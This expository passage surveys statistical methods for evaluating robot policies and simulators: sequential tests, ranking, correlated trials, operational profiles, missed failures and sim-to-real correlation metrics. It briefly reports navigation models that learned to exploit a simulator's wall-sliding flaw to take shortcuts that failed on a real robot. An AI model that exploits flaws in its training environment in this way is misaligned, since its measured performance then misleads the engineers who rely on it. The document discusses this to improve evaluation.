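A robot that completes nine-tenths of a task and one that never moves both score zero if only success counts. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the whole score in a betting method called N-SCORE. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the evidence for the new policy changes from *X*ₙ to

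*X*ₙ₊₁ = (1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)) *X*ₙ,

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is the stake. The stake also lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using earlier trials only. If ξ is 0.5, a score of 0.8 against 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 1.15, and the reverse multiplies it by 0.85. The test stops when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better on average, Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%.

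Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential methods to existing data comparing two robot policies, one trained on many tasks before specialising and the other trained only on the task in question. The data included 2,000 runs across five simulated tasks and 500 runs across five hardware tasks.

| | Full batch | Success or failure only | Partial credit (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,000 | 1,280 to 1,510 | 598 |
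| Hardware trials | 500 | 376 to 426 | 286 |

Stopping early reduced the number of simulated runs by roughly 25–35% when runs were scored only as success or failure, and by 70% when they could earn partial credit. On hardware, N-SCORE reduced the number of trials by 43%. An earlier betting method given the same partial-credit scores did slightly better, needing 260 trials, so most of the gain came from the scores rather than the new betting scheme.

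Partial credit also changes what the test measures. A gripper that lifts every package well but drops a few at the last moment can have a higher average score than a clumsier one that drops fewer. If the owners care about dropped packages, they need to count drops or choose a scoring scheme that penalizes each drop heavily.

### Ranking several policies

Seven policies make 21 pairs to compare. If the 10% overall permitted error were split equally among them, as the engineers did for ten software versions, each comparison would be allowed less than 0.5% and would need many more trials. This equal split is known as the Bonferroni correction.

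*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the error allowance among only the pairs of policies it hasn't yet decided. With three policies and a total allowance of 10%, each of the three pairs might start with 3.3%. Once the method has decided one pair, the other two get 5% each, and the last undecided pair gets the full 10%. *AnyRank* also directs new trials to policies whose order is still unclear. It controls the chance that any part of the ranking is wrong, and it leaves policies unranked if the evidence can't separate them.

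Badithela and colleagues tested the method on data from more than 7,000 runs. It ranked four policies with about half as many hardware trials as the Bonferroni correction needed. It could rank only four of seven policies, even with all the available data.

Public leaderboards often use Bradley-Terry models, which turn head-to-head preferences into a complete ranking. These rankings can be wrong no matter how much data they use. Suppose one policy scores 1 on 70% of its runs and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.8 or 0.9 equally often. The second has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but the first wins 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, so the model ranks it higher.

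AnyRank can also use a simulator's provisional ranking to divide the initial error allowance. A bad simulator can waste trials but can't invalidate the result. A good simulator saved few trials. In a towel-folding task, a video-generating simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the policies' real performance, but using it cut hardware trials only from 204 to 195. In a carrot-moving task where the correlation was 0.18, the method needed slightly more trials with the simulator than without it.

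## What must be true of the trials for these bounds to hold?

The 299-trial test rules out a 1% failure probability only if the engineers draw the trials from the operational distribution, test the same arm they will deploy, and detect and record every failure. The outcome of one pick must also not change the probability of failure on another. Sequential tests let the engineers choose when to stop, but they depend on the same conditions. The gambler's odds are fair only if a bad arm has at least a 1% chance of failing on every pick, whatever happened on the picks before it.

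### Sixty trials in six sessions

Robot trials usually come in batches. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons their outcomes may be correlated. Picks made on the same day share the same lighting, suction cups and camera position, so a problem with any one of these can make many picks fail.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a shirt-folding policy before and after reorganising their laboratory. The policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the change. Afterwards, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions, including four from positions where it had always succeeded.

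Suppose the warehouse engineers run their 60 trials as ten picks in each of six sessions. Write *r* for the correlation between the outcomes of two picks in the same session. It is 0 if the picks are independent and 1 if every pick in a session ends the same way. A single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The number of failures in a session of *m* picks has variance

*m* *p*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1) *r* *p*(1 − *p*) = *m* *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

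The first term comes from the individual picks and the second from the correlated pairs. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, and *n* clustered trials measure the failure rate only as precisely as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. This is the **effective sample size**.

| Correlation within a session | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound after 60 clean trials |
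|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 41 | 7.0% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 39.3% |

The last column treats the effective number of trials as the actual number, which is a rough approximation. If each session's failure probability comes from a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.1 gives an exact bound of 7.0% instead of 9.1%.

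Extra picks in the same six sessions add less and less information. At a within-session correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of picks would give only as much information as 60 independent ones. Spreading the original 60 picks over 12 sessions raises the effective number from 32 to 43.

Trials can also cluster by robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 60 trials per task on each of two robots, and notes that robots of the same model can differ in hardware and calibration. If outcomes on the same robot had a correlation of only 0.02, the 120 trials for a task would provide about as much evidence about robots of that model in general as 55 independent trials.

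Sometimes the trials inside a cluster affect each other directly. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a robot works through industrial jobs without resets, so each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper recommends either treating a whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the links between jobs, and warns that the usual corrections for clustering can be unreliable with few runs. The engineers have only six sessions, so they can't estimate *r* well from their own data.

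### An assessor who only suspects a link

An assessor may have no value for *r*, just a suspicion that the outcomes are related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate what this suspicion costs. In their model, each outcome depends on the one before it. The model has two parameters: the failure probability *x*, and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals *x*, the outcomes are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes both come in streaks, and if it is smaller, they tend to alternate. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

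(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

An arm that fails on 1% of picks has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test if the picks are independent, but a 22% chance if half of its failures are immediately followed by another. If λ is 1, the first pick determines the outcome of all the others, and the arm has a 99% chance of passing however long the test is.

The assessor doesn't need to choose a λ. They state a probability *d* that the outcomes are positively correlated, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the least favourable prior that fits. Take the assessor who is 80% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1%. The least favourable prior attaches all the doubt to arms just above 1% and sets their λ to 1. Worst-case confidence after *n* clean trials is then

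0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + (0.2 − *d*) × 0.99ⁿ + *d* × 0.99).

A doubt of 1% raises the number of clean trials needed from 157 to 179. With a doubt of 5%, confidence never reaches 95%. It peaks at 93.8% after roughly 570 clean trials, then falls to 86% after 10,000 and 10% after 50,000.

Confidence falls because an arm with a failure probability of 0.0001 has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 independent picks without a failure, while a bad arm with perfectly correlated picks does so 99% of the time. Salako and Zhao suggest that perfect correlation can have ordinary causes, such as every test being too easy or a detector missing failures.

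Their own example shows a larger effect. After 100,000 failure-free tests of a system that can't be free of faults, the 99% bound on its failure probability is 0.000047 if the tests are independent. A 0.35% doubt that the tests are independent raises the bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), reports the same rise and fall for three assessors with fully specified priors.

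The decline stops if the assessor's 80% is a belief that the system has no faults, but with a 5% doubt, confidence still levels off at 94.2%. A few failures can also help, because they rule out perfect correlation. After those failures, confidence can approach certainty over a great many more trials if the assessor's doubt is small and they can justify a lower limit on the failure probability.

An engineer who has watched the arm reset between picks may reject perfect correlation outright. The model also links each outcome only to the previous one, so it can't describe the effect of a month of bad weather. Still, for an assessor with a 5% doubt that the trials are independent, evidence that the packages vary and the failure detector works is more useful than another ten thousand picks without a failure.

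### Conditions that the trials leave out

Suppose the engineers run all 299 trials with rigid boxes and see no failures. They can be 95% confident that the arm fails on less than 1% of boxes. But 10% of its work is crumpled plastic bags, and for all these trials reveal, it could drop every one. The bound on its overall failure probability is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

More boxes could never bring this below 10%. The engineers have to test some bags, though not necessarily in proportion. If they test 30 of each, and the arm fails on one box and nine bags, the raw failure rate is 16.7%. **Reweighting** multiplies each condition's failure rate by its share of actual use:

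0.9 × 1/30 + 0.1 × 9/30 = 6.0%.

The shares come from the operational distribution, which software engineers call an **operational profile**. Car developers usually specify an operational design domain, which lists the conditions a car should handle but not how often it will meet them. Testers can't reweight without those frequencies.

They also matter when engineers choose which faults to fix. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers who look for difficult scenarios may find many faults like these, and fixing them would barely change the failure rate.

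The profile is an estimate too. If bags turn out to be 20% of the work, the 6.0% becomes 8.7%. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a method for comparing a set of test scenarios with the conditions of use when testers have only limited data on those conditions. The method gives a range for how well the two match instead of a single score.

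### Software that is "proven in use"

Companies often want to reuse old software based on its operating record. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a typical case in which a client wants to run safety-critical software on an operating system that has logged about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million per hour takes 30 million such hours, so the record appears more than sufficient.

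Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument. The operating system keeps information in memory while it runs, so its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started. One independent trial is therefore a whole session from start-up to shutdown, including the full sequence of inputs and their timing. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The record supports a prediction only if the new use has exactly the same distribution of inputs, and they can't see how anyone would show that in practice.

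They require the inputs to be "identical" to those in the old record because of cases like maintenance modes. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a mode in which the software stops doing its normal job. If that combination is absent from the old record but occurs occasionally in the new application, the software will fail occasionally, even though the inputs otherwise match the record.

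This standard is too strict for modest claims. If 99.9% of the arm's new work follows the old distribution and 0.1% is unfamiliar, the unfamiliar packages can add at most 0.1 percentage points to its failure probability, which hardly matters for a 1% bound. But if the claim is one failure in ten million, even one unfamiliar input in a million could make the true failure rate ten times the claimed rate.

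The tester may not know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood tell of developers who had tried to make sure their software didn't depend on GPS, and who assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Some systems meet the conditions. A nuclear protection system, for example, may start from the same state on every demand, act briefly and then reset, so it keeps nothing in memory that could link one demand to the next.

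### Failures that nobody records

If the arm's logging software catches only half of all failures, 299 trials with no logged failures support a bound of 2%, not 1%. In general, engineers should divide the bound by the share of failures they catch.

Ladkin and Littlewood require that share to be 100%, including failures that other failures hide. Observers can disagree about whether a run failed, even when they are watching closely. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over as it put it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

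When a safety monitor intervenes, it can be impossible to observe whether the system would have failed without it. If a self-driving car's monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that the answer depends on the model the analysts use.

In their comparison of logs, leaving out the type of error (false alarm or missed danger) makes no difference until the first error occurs, but it can make a huge difference after that. Suppose an assessor has justified a lower limit on the rate of each type of error, and the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log gives the type, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, whereas the calculation without the type gives roughly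 a thousandth of that number.

The second calculation may not be cautious, even though both use the least favourable prior. That prior is the worst case only for the evidence and model in the calculation, and the second calculation's model has just one type of error. To address this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the detailed calculation for every possible combination of error types and keeping the lowest confidence. After two errors of unknown type, for example, the assessor would try two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each.

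### After an update

A software update produces a new system, so strictly speaking the old bound no longer applies. Restarting the trials after every update could mean that testing never ends, but counting all the old trials means assuming that the update didn't make failures more likely.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a compromise for changes in operating conditions. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%,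 and further winter driving adds little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The 90% has some support in this example, because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. Similar statistics are rarely available for a software update. A change that improves the arm's grip on bags could worsen its grip on boxes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite related methods for improved vehicles, but those methods also require an argument that the new version is better.

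Engineers face a similar choice when the arm fails during a test and they repair the fault. They can restart the count, or they can keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative. In the warehouse example, which option is stricter depends on when the failure occurs. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 298 clean trials for a 1% bound, or 472 trials in total if one of them fails. After a failure at trial 50, keeping the record requires 422 more trials, compared with 298 for a fresh start. After a failure at trial 250, it requires only 222 more, so restarting is stricter. If the repair made the arm worse, keeping the record could be badly misleading.

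### What a tester can check

Good test procedures prevent some of these problems. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who writes the success criteria not judge the runs. *Mulligan* (2026) ran competing policies from 50 shared starting states, mixed them within a session, and hid from the operator which one was running. Because the runs were mixed, changes in lighting or motor temperature affected all the policies. This protects a comparison between policies, but not a bound on one policy's failure probability, because unusually favorable conditions that day can lower every policy's observed failure rate.

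Engineers can check for drift by repeating some of the first session's trials at the end. They can test the failure detector by dropping packages on purpose. If it catches 60 drops out of 60, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of drops like those, though real failures may be harder to spot.

Engineers can also look for clustering by counting the failures in each session, but this check is weak when there are few failures. If the arm fails three times in 60 independent picks, there is a 39% chance that exactly two of the failures fall in the same session and a 2% chance that all three do. Only the second result would be convincing evidence that failures in the same session are linked.

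If the arm never fails, there are no failures to cluster, so engineers can't tell from the record whether the 60 successes were independent or depended on conditions shared within each of the six days. They also can't tell how the arm would handle a type of package that was missing from the trials, whether the mix of packages will change next year, or how many failures both the staff and the sensors missed. They need other evidence for these, such as order records, maintenance logs and tests that deliberately change the surroundings. For example, the software that failed near a GPS jammer could have run for years with a good signal before anyone learned that it needed one.

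## How is agreement between simulation and reality measured?

Researchers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then seeing whether policies that do well in one also do well in the other. They often report a single number, such as a correlation of 0.9. Like an observed failure rate, that number comes from a small sample of trials. It also comes from a small sample of policies, only five or six in many studies.

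Suppose the warehouse engineers have four versions of their gripping software and three candidate simulators. For now, suppose also that they know every success rate exactly. On a set of awkward packages, the rates are:

| | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 70% | 45% | 90% |
| Version B | 80% | 75% | 40% | 80% |
| Version C | 70% | 50% | 35% | 40% |
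| Version D | 40% | 25% | 20% | 70% |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Mean maximum rank violation** | | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 15 points | 35 points | 15 points |

### Four metrics and what they ignore

Write *Rᵢ* for the real success rate of policy *i*, *Sᵢ* for its simulated success rate, and *N* for the number of policies. (Failure rates would give the same results.)

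**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the policies follow a straight line on a plot of simulated against real success:

Σ(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*) / √(Σ(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)² × Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)²),

where *S̄* and *R̄* are the averages over all the policies. It runs from −1 to 1. For simulator X, in squared percentage points, this is 1,400/√(1,550 × 1,400), or 0.95. Pearson correlation ignores any constant offset or scaling, so simulator Y gets a perfect 1 despite halving every success rate. It also marks down a simulator whose points follow a curve, even if the order is right.

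**Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1)),

where *dᵢ* is the difference between policy *i*'s real and simulated ranks. It ignores the size of the gaps between policies. Simulator X swaps A and B, which differ by 10 points in reality, and simulator Z swaps C and D, which differ by 30. Both score 0.80.

**Mean maximum rank violation** weights each mistake by its real cost. For each policy, take all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, find the largest real gap among them, and then average over the policies:

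(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*|, counting only pairs in the wrong order.

For simulator X, this is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05, and for Z it is 0.15. Zero means a perfect ranking. The metric uses the simulated rates only for their order. It also can't exceed the spread of the real rates, so if four policies all succeed between 94% and 97% of the time, even the worst simulator scores no more than 0.03.

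**Mean absolute error** is the average of |*Sᵢ* − *Rᵢ*|. It does not account for order. X and Z tie at 15 points even though engineers relying on Z would prefer D to C, and Y has the largest error but the best ranking.

### Where the metrics came from

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that engineers should judge simulators by whether the comparisons made in them hold in reality, not by how realistic they look. They proposed measuring this with the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results, which they named the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. To calculate it, they scanned a laboratory room in 3D and had nine navigation models drive a small robot around cardboard obstacles, both in the room and in the scanned copy. Each model drove five routes in each of three obstacle layouts and repeated each route three times, for a total of 810 runs,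 half of them physical. The physical runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it. The models had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped on contact.

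Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, at 11 levels of movement noise, and kept the setting with the highest correlation, 0.844. But they chose among these 22 settings using the same nine models on which they reported the result, so the correlation might be lower with other models.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) later introduced rank violation in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They argued that Pearson correlation can change greatly because of trivial differences when policies perform about equally well, and that Spearman correlation counts a trivial swap in ranking as heavily as a serious one. They also built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot-arm policies trained on real data, and reported strong correlations between simulated and real performance over about 1,500 evaluation runs.

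### What recent comparisons found

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulation benchmarks, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers tested five recent policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They used nine tabletop tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm, and varied the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle. They ran each combination of policy, task and variation 20 times in simulation and 5 times on the real arm, for a total of 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones.

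| Spearman correlation with reality | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Changed layout | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Changed instruction | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Changed object | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| **Average rank violation** | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

The averages hide differences between conditions. VLA-Arena's simulated ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the instruction changed, but was no better than chance when the appearance changed. SIMPLER's average also leaves out changed objects and two of the nine tasks.

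REALM's average rose to 0.875 after the researchers gave the policies extra training inside the simulator. The training was meant to accustom the policies to the simulated images, but it made some of them worse at some tasks. Of the amounts tested, ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With twenty, the policies began to overfit to the simulator, and the simulator became less accurate at predicting which changes would most reduce their performance.

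Other groups use video-generating models as simulators. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports that one such model accurately ranked eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy over 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged success from eight-second generated clips. The whole study included more than 1,600 physical trials. For the strongest version, the team also predicted the effect of a new background, small and large distracting toys, and an unfamiliar object. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, but it covers only one policy, so it doesn't show how well the simulator compares policies.

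*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher correlation, this time across different policies. Its video model, HF-WM, predicted the outcomes of six policies in 90 matched sessions each, and the language model GPT-5 judged success from the videos. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, the Spearman correlation was 0.956 and the mean absolute error was 2.4 percentage points. The rank violation was only 0.002 because the only ranking mistake was a predicted tie between two policies whose real records differed by one success.

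However, HF-WM's task was easier than that of most simulators, because it was given each policy's sequence of actions and had to predict only their effects. In the Veo study, the policy chose its actions by looking at generated images, so errors in the images could also change which actions it chose.

### How much can five policies show?

Statisticians usually put an interval around a correlation *r* with Fisher's transformation,

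*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*N* − 3). For a correlation of 0.80 over five policies, *z* is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.29 to 2.48, which converts back to correlations from −0.28 to 0.99. The result is compatible with a nearly perfect simulator and with a useless one.

The same calculation gives these intervals for published Pearson correlations:

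| Result | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, competition settings | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Kadian and colleagues, tuned settings | 9 | 0.844 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| REALM, changed layout | 5 | 0.865 | −0.07 to 0.99 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

HF-WM's interval is narrow, even with six points, because the sampling error of a correlation shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. These intervals are rough because Fisher's method assumes that the policies are a random sample from a normally distributed population, whereas researchers choose them by hand.

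Spearman correlations over five policies are just as fragile. Five policies have 120 possible orders, and eight of them score 0.80 or more, so a simulator that ordered policies at random would do this well about 7% of the time. The comparison of SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM contains 11 such rankings. If all 11 were random, the chance of at least one scoring 0.80 or more would be slightly better than even. Three did, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. The simulators therefore carry some information about the real ranking, but the data can't establish much about any single simulated ranking.

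In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues turned video scans of six real scenes into simulations and compared five policies over 600 physical trials. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.83. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from their recorded runs and recalculating the correlation. These intervals show how much the result might change if the trials were repeated with the same five policies, but not if they were run with five others. They also found a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots. Only four of their policies had RoboArena scores, so Fisher's interval runs from 0.33 to 1.00.

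### When the physical results are noisy

The engineers don't know the actual success rates in their table. If they split their 60 physical trials equally among the four versions, each gets 15. Version A's actual success rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's, but there is about a 30% chance that B will match or beat A in the trials. If that happens, simulator X, which wrongly ranks B first, could look right, and Y and Z could look wrong.

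On average, this noise makes good simulators look worse. Suppose the true success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 50%. With 20 physical trials per policy, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 11 points. Even a simulator that reproduced every true rate exactly would have a correlation with the measured rates of only about

10/√(10² + 11²) = 0.67.

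With 90 trials per policy, the figure would be about 0.89.

Under changed layouts, REALM's ranking differed from the physical ranking only by swapping two neighboring policies. A rank violation of 0.008 over five policies means that the two policies' measured physical success rates differed by about 2 percentage points, or roughly one success in the 45 physical trials each had. If the true gap were 2 points and both policies succeeded about half the time, 45 trials of each would produce a tie or the wrong order nearly half the time, so REALM's order may well be correct. VLA-Arena's rank violation of 0.188 under changed appearance is much harder to attribute to chance.

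*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between its simulated picking results and 752 real picking trials from RoboArena. More trials make the estimate of each policy's real success rate more precise, but the sample size for the correlation is still the number of policies.

### Mixing weak and strong policies

A simulator's correlation also depends on how different the policies are. Suppose its errors vary from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 10 points and have nothing to do with how good the policy is. If σ is the standard deviation of the real success rates, the correlation is about

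σ/√(σ² + 10²).

For policies ranging from hopeless to excellent, with σ = 30, the correlation is 0.95. It falls to 0.71 when σ = 10 and to 0.29 when σ = 3, although the simulator is equally accurate in all three cases. Researchers can therefore raise the correlation by including a policy that barely works, even if they could reject that policy without a simulator.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on four tasks, using four types of policy, each saved at several stages of training. Early versions are usually worse than finished ones both in simulation and in reality, so including them widens the range of performance and can raise the correlation. Versions of the same policy probably also share many of their simulation errors, so ten saved versions provide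 less evidence than ten separately designed policies.

Pooling results from easy and hard tasks can be even more misleading. Suppose two policies succeed on 90% and 80% of attempts at an easy task, and on 20% and 10% at a hard one. A simulator predicts 80% and 90% for the easy task, and 10% and 20% for the hard one. It ranks the policies backwards on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation over the four points is 0.96 because it correctly predicts that one task is harder.

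*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) pools results from four methods of learning from human videos across four tasks, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.89 between simulation and reality. In simulation, the methods succeeded in 57–82% of attempts at putting a mug on a plate but only 2–35% of attempts at putting a toy donut on a peg. Differences between tasks must therefore account for some of the correlation. Separate correlations for each task would measure how well the simulator compares methods, though each would have only four points.

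### Why the next policy may not fit

Engineers want a simulator to predict results for policies they haven't tested physically. A correlation measured on tested policies supports those predictions only if the simulator's errors are similar for the untested ones, and they may not be.

New policies may use different sensors. SIMPLER pastes simulated objects onto photographs of real backgrounds, and Jain and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a camera that moves with the robot's wrist, which most recent policies use. They also say that SIMPLER correlates poorly with reality for recent policies, and its average of 0.40 in the three-way comparison fits that. (The robot and tasks in that comparison also differed from those in the original study, so the newer policies may not be the only cause.)

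Policies can also differ in how well they handle simulated images. One of the five policies that Jain and colleagues tested lost more performance in simulation than the others. They suspect this is because its base model had not been pretrained on robot data. A simulator will underrate such a policy relative to other policies, even if the simulator ranked a previous set well.

Choosing policies by their simulated scores makes the problem worse. If engineers try 20 new versions in simulation and keep the highest-scoring one, they favor versions that the simulator overrates as well as versions that are good. The wall-sliding robots are an extreme case, since their training rewarded them for exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The best candidates also tend to be close in quality, so even small errors can change their order.

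The obvious safeguard is to tune a simulator on some policies and test it on others, but few groups have enough policies. If Kadian and colleagues had tuned on six models and tested on three, Fisher's formula couldn't have given an interval, because it divides by √(*N* − 3), which would have been zero. Engineers who keep developing new software can instead record the simulator's prediction of which version is better before each physical comparison, then count how often the prediction is right. If it is right in all of ten independent comparisons, they can be 95% confident that the simulator's predictions are right in at least 74% of comparisons like those.

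## Does a simulator that ranks systems correctly also get their failure probabilities right?

A simulator can rank systems correctly and still get their failure probabilities wrong. Suppose it gives four versions of the warehouse arm's software failure probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, and the real ones are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is zero, but every simulated probability is ten times too low. If the owners will accept any version that fails on no more than 1% of picks, all four pass in simulation, but only the first actually meets that limit.

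The mean absolute error does little to show when predicted failure probabilities are wrong, because the same error matters far more when failures are rare. It is 2.25 percentage points here, slightly less than the 2.4 points that Tu and colleagues reported for their video model.

A short physical test could also miss the problem. The best version has a 55% chance of completing 60 picks without a failure. With 300 picks, the engineers would have an 80% chance of seeing at least two failures, which would be hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.1%.

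A simulator can also predict failure probabilities fairly accurately but rank the systems wrongly. Suppose four versions of a system have real failure probabilities of 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 2.3%, and the simulator predicts 2.3%, 2.2%, 2.1% and 2.0%. Every prediction is within 15% of the real value, but the order is exactly backwards. An engineer who relied on this ranking would install the worst version instead of the best, which would add only three failures per thousand picks.

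Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the simulator must get right |
|---|---|
| Which version to install | The order of the versions |
| How many people to hire to pick up dropped packages | The failure probability |
| Whether the arm meets a 1% limit | Which side of 1% the failure probability is on |
| Whether the arm drops fewer packages than a human worker | The failure probability, since nobody simulated the worker and the errors can't cancel |
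| What to repair first | How often each kind of failure happens |

### A test for matching failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for the second kind of agreement, which they call **Risk Estimation Fidelity**. With *r̂* and *ŝ* again standing for the observed physical and simulated failure rates, the simulator meets the standard, for a tolerance ε and an error rate α, if

P(|*ŝ* − *r̂*| < ε) > 1 − α.

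The self-driving example described earlier sets ε at 0.02 and α at 0.05. The near-miss rates were 2.25% in 2,000 simulated scenarios and 3.4% in 500 road scenarios, a difference of −0.0115 with a standard error of

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) = 0.0088.

A normal distribution with that centre and spread has 83% of its area between −0.02 and 0.02, so the simulator fails. Nearly all of the other 17% lies below −0.02, where the simulator underestimates the near-miss rate by more than two percentage points.

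The engineers then revise the simulator, and the new version produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios. The difference shrinks to −0.005, the confidence rises to 95.1%, and the simulator passes, though it would have failed with 57 near-misses.

Passing this test is a modest achievement, because a tolerance of two percentage points around 3.4% allows any rate from 1.4% to 5.4%. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases, but checking it can take many trials. Measuring a failure rate to within about half its value takes around 15 failures, which means about 440 road scenarios at a rate of 3.4% and 150,000 at a rate of one in 10,000.

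In the last part of the example, the engineers run the approved simulator on 50,000 scenarios and get 1,415 near-misses, which gives a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 road scenarios on their own are compatible with a rate from about 2.0% to 5.4%, so a reader who took the narrower interval for the road's rate would be badly overconfident.

### When neither sample contains a failure

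Suppose the engineers care about a collision that happens in one road scenario in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios will include no such collision. If the 2,000 simulated scenarios include none either, both observed rates and both estimated variances are zero. The formula then gives 100% confidence for any tolerance, so even a simulator in which cars can't collide would pass.

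The exact bounds reflect the uncertainty better. After 500 road scenarios without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 0.6%, which is 60 times the true value.

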